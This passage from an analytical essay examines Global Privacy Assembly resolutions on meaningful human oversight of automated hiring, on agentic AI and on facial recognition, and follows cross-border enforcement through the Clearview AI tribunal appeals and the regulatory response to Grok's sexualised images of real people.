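The members distinguished oversight, which runs through the whole decision-making process, from review, which happens after a decision and lets the person affected present their case. In 2020 they had mainly offered individuals review. They now also noted that a decision counts as fully automated if human oversight is not sufficient and meaningful. Where the law lets people refuse such decisions, an employer therefore cannot avoid that right by having a recruiter approve each decision without properly considering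 it.

They listed six considerations that may affect whether oversight is meaningful:

- **Agency:** the recruiter can overrule the software and need not fear the consequences.
- **Clarity of role:** she knows whether she is checking a decision, accepting or rejecting a recommendation, or treating the score as one input among many.
- **Knowledge and expertise:** she understands recruitment, the software's limits and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.
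- **Resources:** she has enough time, a reasonable workload, and information about the training data and the logic of the decision.
- **Timing and effectiveness:** she can step in before the decision does harm, which here means before the rejection letters go out.
- **Evaluation and accountability:** her employer judges her on how diligently she checked, and remains accountable for the result.

Time is the hardest of these to provide. Reading 2,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, and employers buy such software to save that time. If the recruiter reads only the 100 highest-scoring applications, nobody oversees the other 1,900.

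The members accepted that checking every decision is sometimes impractical, and suggested analysing samples instead. A sample of rejections could show that the software treats career gaps unfairly, but it would not help a candidate outside the sample. The members also did not make clear whether her rejection would count as fully automated.

Their best practical idea is a test they called "secret shopping". The chain would deliberately show the recruiter wrong decisions, such as a low score for an obviously strong candidate, to see whether she noticed. It would also record when she overruled the software and look for patterns. Unlike a signature on a form, these checks produce evidence about whether the oversight works. The records also guard against the opposite problem, where the recruiter overrules a sound recommendation because of her own bias.

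The resolution sets no minimum, because "some or all" of the six considerations may matter in a given case. An employer that satisfies three of them therefore cannot tell whether it has done enough. The members also warned that oversight cannot make up for bad system design, and said that organisations should first decide whether AI suits the task. Still, the request to companies is firmer than the 2020 one, which used the word "consider". The members urged companies to designate competent, trained and properly resourced overseers.

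### Agents and the 2026 resolution

Agentic AI, the subject of one of the November 2026 resolutions that CNIL listed, makes human oversight harder to arrange. The supermarket's software produces one score per applicant, which a recruiter can check. An agent might search for candidates, write to them, compare their answers and schedule interviews. It may have made hundreds of small choices by the time a person sees the shortlist. Timo Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026), argues that systems which set up their own workflows with limited human oversight challenge the law's assumptions about consent and purpose limitation. An employer can't easily tell an applicant the purpose of using her data if nobody knows at the start what the agent will do with it.

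A later study provides some evidence from organisations themselves, which the 2020 survey lacked. In July 2026, Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, began studying 15 organisations that develop or use AI agents. According to Choi Hyo-kyung's report for iNews24 (2026), he found that a person usually gave final approval for actions with serious effects, such as payments, changes to personal data and transfers of data outside the organisation. Yet eight of the 15 said the status and responsibility of the parties involved were legally uncertain, more than named any other issue. Seven were concerned about how much of a user's authority an agent may exercise.

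Fifteen organisations are too few to represent an industry, and they were describing their own practice. But their main uncertainty was how to divide responsibility, which the members left open in 2020 when they made both developers and users responsible. Agents add a third party, the supplier of the outside tools they use. Kim recommended that official guidance allocate responsibility among all three and specify which tasks an agent may complete without human approval. Korea's data protection authority planned to use his findings in guidance due by the end of 2026.

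## Facial recognition and joint enforcement across borders

Members adopted a resolution on facial recognition at the same online session as the accountability resolution. Facial recognition software identifies a person or verifies their identity by comparing an image of their face with stored images. The ICO and Australia's privacy authority sponsored the facial recognition resolution, with eleven co-sponsors. Three months earlier, the two authorities had opened a joint investigation into Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-matching database from photographs it found on the web.

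### The resolutions of 2020 and 2022

In the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), members accepted that the technology could benefit security and public safety, but they also listed its dangers. It makes widespread surveillance possible, and it can misidentify people or give biased results. It also relies on lifelong features, so people cannot replace their facial data after a leak as they would a password. People may not know that software has examined them, which leaves them little chance to object. Members also feared for freedom of expression and association, presumably because people may avoid a protest if cameras can identify them there.

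The members were particularly worried about live identification in public spaces, the use of live facial recognition to find people with COVID-19 symptoms or people breaking quarantine, the matching of photographs against databases compiled from sources such as social media, and the possibility that a system could be put to new uses after it was installed. Clearview's business was this kind of photograph matching, though the members did not name the company.

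The members briefly reiterated the importance of privacy by design, necessity and proportionality, transparency and accountability (including when the police use the technology), fairness, an ethical approach to biometric data, and legal frameworks "fit for purpose". They did not address these points to anyone in particular. Only governments can supply legal frameworks, but the members did not tell them what a suitable law would contain. They also did not call for a ban or a pause on any named use. Their firmest statement was that nobody should use facial recognition "where the purpose can reasonably be achieved by less intrusive means".

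The members also directed their working groups on enforcement and on AI to consider when facial recognition poses the greatest risk, write a set of agreed principles for adoption in October 2021, and promote them among developers and users. The Global Privacy Assembly lists no resolution on facial recognition for 2021, and its members did not adopt the principles until 2022, in Istanbul, a year after Denham had left the chair. The law firm Marval's *Argentina Cosponsors Global Privacy Assembly's Resolution on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) treats the principles as fulfilling the 2020 commitment.

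The resolution sets out six principles. According to Biometric Update's *Global data privacy regulators set resolution on facial recognition at annual meeting*, an organisation needs a clear legal basis, must establish that its use of facial recognition is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, should assess the effect on human rights, and should be open with the people affected. The other two principles cover accountability and compliance with data protection rules. Much of this repeats what the members said in 2020, but they now expect the organisation to justify its use of the technology. A shop that cannot show why it needs facial recognition, for example, should not use it, even if nobody has proved that the system does harm.

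### Necessity and proportionality at a shopping centre

Suppose a shopping centre has banned 50 people for theft and wants cameras at its doors to recognise them. The software would turn every visitor's face into a set of measurements and compare them with those of the 50 banned people.

The cameras are not necessary if guards, security tags or locked cabinets would cut theft about as well. The centre should use those instead, because they do not involve taking biometric data from everyone who walks in. The word "reasonably" means the centre need not go to extremes, such as posting a guard at every shelf, but it would have to show that it had considered cheaper and more ordinary options, and it could not rely on the cameras being convenient.

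Facial recognition may be disproportionate even when nothing else would work. If 20,000 people visit each day, five of them banned, and the software wrongly flags one innocent visitor in every thousand, security staff would receive about 20 false alarms a day, or four for each banned person who came. Thousands more visitors would have their faces scanned for no benefit to themselves. The centre could improve the balance by listing only violent offenders, immediately deleting scans of everyone else and having a trained person check each match. Finding a kidnapped child could be a strong reason to scan 20,000 faces, but preventing the theft of a few shirts is a weak one, so the scanning might still be disproportionate even with these safeguards.

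The 2020 wording gives a workable test of necessity but no method for this weighing, so regulators could in good faith reach different conclusions about the same shopping centre. Denham set out her own office's approach to live facial recognition in two formal opinions, a 2019 opinion on police use and a 2021 opinion on wider use in public places.

### What authorities can share

When two authorities investigate the same company, they can exchange complaints, technical analysis and the company's answers, as far as their secrecy laws allow. This avoids duplicated work and makes it harder for the company to give each regulator a different story. But neither authority can use the other's powers, and each has to reach its own decision. The ICO can impose a fine, while Canada's privacy commissioner cannot even issue a binding order under the present private-sector law. A court reviewing a British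 penalty will also ask whether the company broke British law, which an Australian finding does not establish.

The ICO and the Australian authority worked under the Assembly's 2014 Global Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation Arrangement and a memorandum of understanding between the two authorities. The Arrangement gives participants a common basis for requesting help and protecting the information they receive. It does not legally oblige them to help, and national law prevails over it.

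Between 2011 and 2019, members adopted six resolutions on enforcing the law together, a sign that they found cooperation difficult. The last, adopted in Tirana during Denham's first year as chair, was about "practical instruments and continued legal efforts". Commissioners can set up contact lists, shared methods and regular calls themselves, but they need legislatures to make legal changes, because signing an arrangement does not free a regulator from a statute that forbids it to disclose evidence. Denham's proposed global accord would have faced the same limit.

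Between annual meetings, members discuss joint enforcement in the International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group. The group was one of two that had to produce the facial recognition principles, and in 2026 it coordinated a joint statement on AI-generated images.

### Speaking between annual meetings

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Joint Statements on Emerging Global Issues* (2020) gave the Assembly a settled way to make statements in its members' name between closed sessions, which it had lacked. The ICO sponsored the resolution as chair of the Assembly, alongside Australia's authority, which chaired the subcommittee on strategy, and eighteen others co-sponsored it. The text had gone through a consultation in June 2020, after members commented on a proposal from the year before.

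It provides for two kinds of statement. If an issue needs a statement within days, the Executive Committee can issue one by unanimous decision, as long as the content is uncontroversial. This procedure was modelled on the committee's statements on COVID-19 and on a gunman's 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch. If there is more time, the committee can propose a statement by the whole membership. Members get at least seven days to comment on a draft before the opt-out period begins.

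Under the opt-out rule, an authority that never replies counts as a supporter. If each of the 130 members answered separately, 14 would have to object or abstain to stop a statement. In practice fewer would be needed, because each country counts once. Even if a statement were stopped, the willing authorities could publish it in their own names, without the Assembly's logo.

Statements by the whole membership must be factual and may discuss the principles only in general terms. This makes them rather bland, but it is sensible because any member may later have to investigate the company concerned, and an authority that had already condemned it would invite a complaint of bias. The Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Newsletter* (2020) described the aim of the new strategy as "speaking with one voice". In practice, members could speak jointly about a technology much more easily than about a company.

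### Clearview AI

Clearview's software crawls the public internet and copies images of faces, along with some of the information around them, into a database. A client, typically a police force, uploads a photograph of someone it wants to identify, and the software returns images of similar faces with links to where they appeared. A person could be in the database because a friend posted a wedding photograph, and would have no reason to suspect it.

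The joint investigation began in July 2020 and led to separate decisions. In October 2021 Australia's authority found that Clearview had broken Australian privacy law by collecting sensitive information without consent and by unfair means. It ordered the company to stop and to destroy what it had collected from Australia. At the end of November, in the last days of Denham's term as Information Commissioner, the ICO announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million.

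Her successor, John Edwards, made the final decision. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview about £7.5 million, less than half the provisional figure. It found that the company had no lawful reason for collecting the images, had not treated people fairly or openly, and had no process to stop it keeping the data indefinitely. The ICO also issued an enforcement notice requiring Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it held.

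Clearview appealed, and the dispute since then has been over whether the ICO had jurisdiction. The company is American and its clients are foreign governments. Article 3 of the GDPR covers a company outside the territory if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people inside it. Article 2 excludes certain activities wherever they happen. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal found that Article 3 covered Clearview but that Article 2 excluded its activities, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025). The ICO therefore lost, and the tribunal did not consider whether Clearview had treated anyone unfairly.

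On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that result, finding for the Commissioner on three of four grounds (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal* explains that the tribunal read "monitoring" broadly. It can include passively collecting, sorting and storing material such as photographs with a view to profiling someone later, even if nobody is actively watching. The tribunal also accepted that one company's processing can relate to monitoring carried out by another party, so Clearview's own processing can be covered if the police use its results to track a suspect.

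The other main question was whether Clearview's work for foreign governments put it outside the law. States are generally immune from one another's courts, and the company's clients were exercising state powers. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, the tribunal held that this immunity protects a state's own servants and agents but does not extend to commercial activities. This seems right, because otherwise a company could escape privacy law by choosing foreign governments as its customers, and the people in the photographs would lose their protection.

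Clearview obtained permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, which listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026) notes that both the EU and the UK versions of the GDPR are at issue. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three grounds as described by Privacy International, a charity that intervened on the ICO's side. On this account, Clearview must persuade the court that it does not itself monitor behaviour. It must also persuade the court either that its processing does not relate to its clients' monitoring or that serving foreign states exempts it.

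Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and says a deletion order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The claim about deletion has some basis, because a photograph does not usually reveal where its subject lives, so it may be difficult to remove only British residents. But Clearview created this difficulty by collecting the images indiscriminately, and it is a poor reason to leave people without a remedy.

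The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Even if the ICO wins completely, the First-tier Tribunal must still hear Clearview's appeal against the substance of the fine and the notice, which could take the case well beyond five years from the penalty. The ICO might then have to collect the money from a company in the United States, where courts do not generally enforce foreign fines. Australia's privacy commissioner said in August 2024 that she would take no further action against Clearview.

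Cooperation worked for the investigation, which the two authorities controlled. They examined Clearview, a secretive company, together, and both found that it had broken the law. If the Upper Tribunal's reading of the GDPR stands, it will also help the ICO act against other foreign companies that scrape data. But sharing evidence could not establish that British law applied to Clearview, and neither authority could itself delete images from the company's servers.

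### Sixty-one signatures on AI-generated images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexualised images. On 23 February 2026, 61 authorities responded in a statement, which Jersey's data protection authority (JOIC) published as *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026). They did not name X or Grok, but told all organisations that develop or use such systems to build in safeguards against misuse, be open about what the systems can do, remove harmful images quickly on request, and give children extra protection.

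The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, calls the statement a joint statement of the Global Privacy Assembly in *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. The Assembly's enforcement working group did coordinate it, but it does not appear to be a statement by the whole membership under the 2020 procedure. Each authority signed for itself, much as the members had envisaged for willing authorities when the full Assembly would not agree. Because authorities had to choose to sign, each of the 61 signatures is better evidence of support than silence under the opt-out rule would have been, but more than half the Assembly's members did not sign. No authority from the United States signed, although X and xAI are American. Australia's national authority did not sign either, though Queensland's did.

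The signatories issued the statement about two months after the first reports, whereas the ICO took almost two years to fine Clearview. They were quicker because they did not have to gather evidence or hear from a company. For the same reason, the statement is not binding. The authorities said they aimed to share information about their approaches, again only as far as their laws allow. They set no deadline and did not ask any company to reply, and no company seems to have responded publicly.

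X and xAI did respond to an investigation that Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened on 15 January 2026, more than five weeks before the joint statement. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its findings on 11 June in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector. The companies had argued that users were mainly responsible for the images and that the images served personal and artistic purposes. The office answered that X and xAI had to obtain valid consent from the people depicted because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

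Jurisdiction was much easier to establish over X than over Clearview, which had scraped images of British faces for clients elsewhere. X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and earned money from advertisers and subscribers, so the office readily found the "real and substantial connection" that Canadian law requires.

X and xAI disagreed with the findings but promised quarterly reports and independent audits of their safeguards, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). They had added safeguards and begun sweeps for harmful images during the investigation. Dufresne obtained these changes without the power to issue orders, which suggests that publicity and the prospect of new legislation can influence a company that could lose users. He did not consider the matter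 resolved, because the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked.

### Did the decisions rely on the resolutions?

The tribunals in Clearview's case had to interpret the GDPR and the law on state immunity, and a non-binding text could not have settled either. The investigation began three months before members adopted the facial recognition resolution, so the resolution cannot have prompted it. The investigation may well have influenced the resolution, since the two authorities investigating Clearview sponsored it and it lists databases built from social media among its main concerns.

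The Canadian investigation into Grok was also under way before the joint statement existed, and the privacy commissioner's office based its finding about consent on PIPEDA, Canada's private-sector privacy law. The office cited a joint resolution on the best interests of young people to support its point that children's information is particularly sensitive, but the finding did not depend on it. Its view that the makers of a tool cannot pass all responsibility to users is consistent with the 2020 accountability resolution, but it also follows from PIPEDA, which covers organisations that handle personal information in the course of business.

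A resolution may have influenced a penalty decision that does not cite it, because regulators have to justify a penalty by the law that authorises it, even if a discussion at the Assembly persuaded them to take the case. Any influence is more likely to be on which companies they investigate, and published decisions rarely explain that choice. It would be much better evidence if an authority gave a resolution as a reason for opening an inquiry, or if a court used a resolution to interpret an unclear word such as "proportionate".
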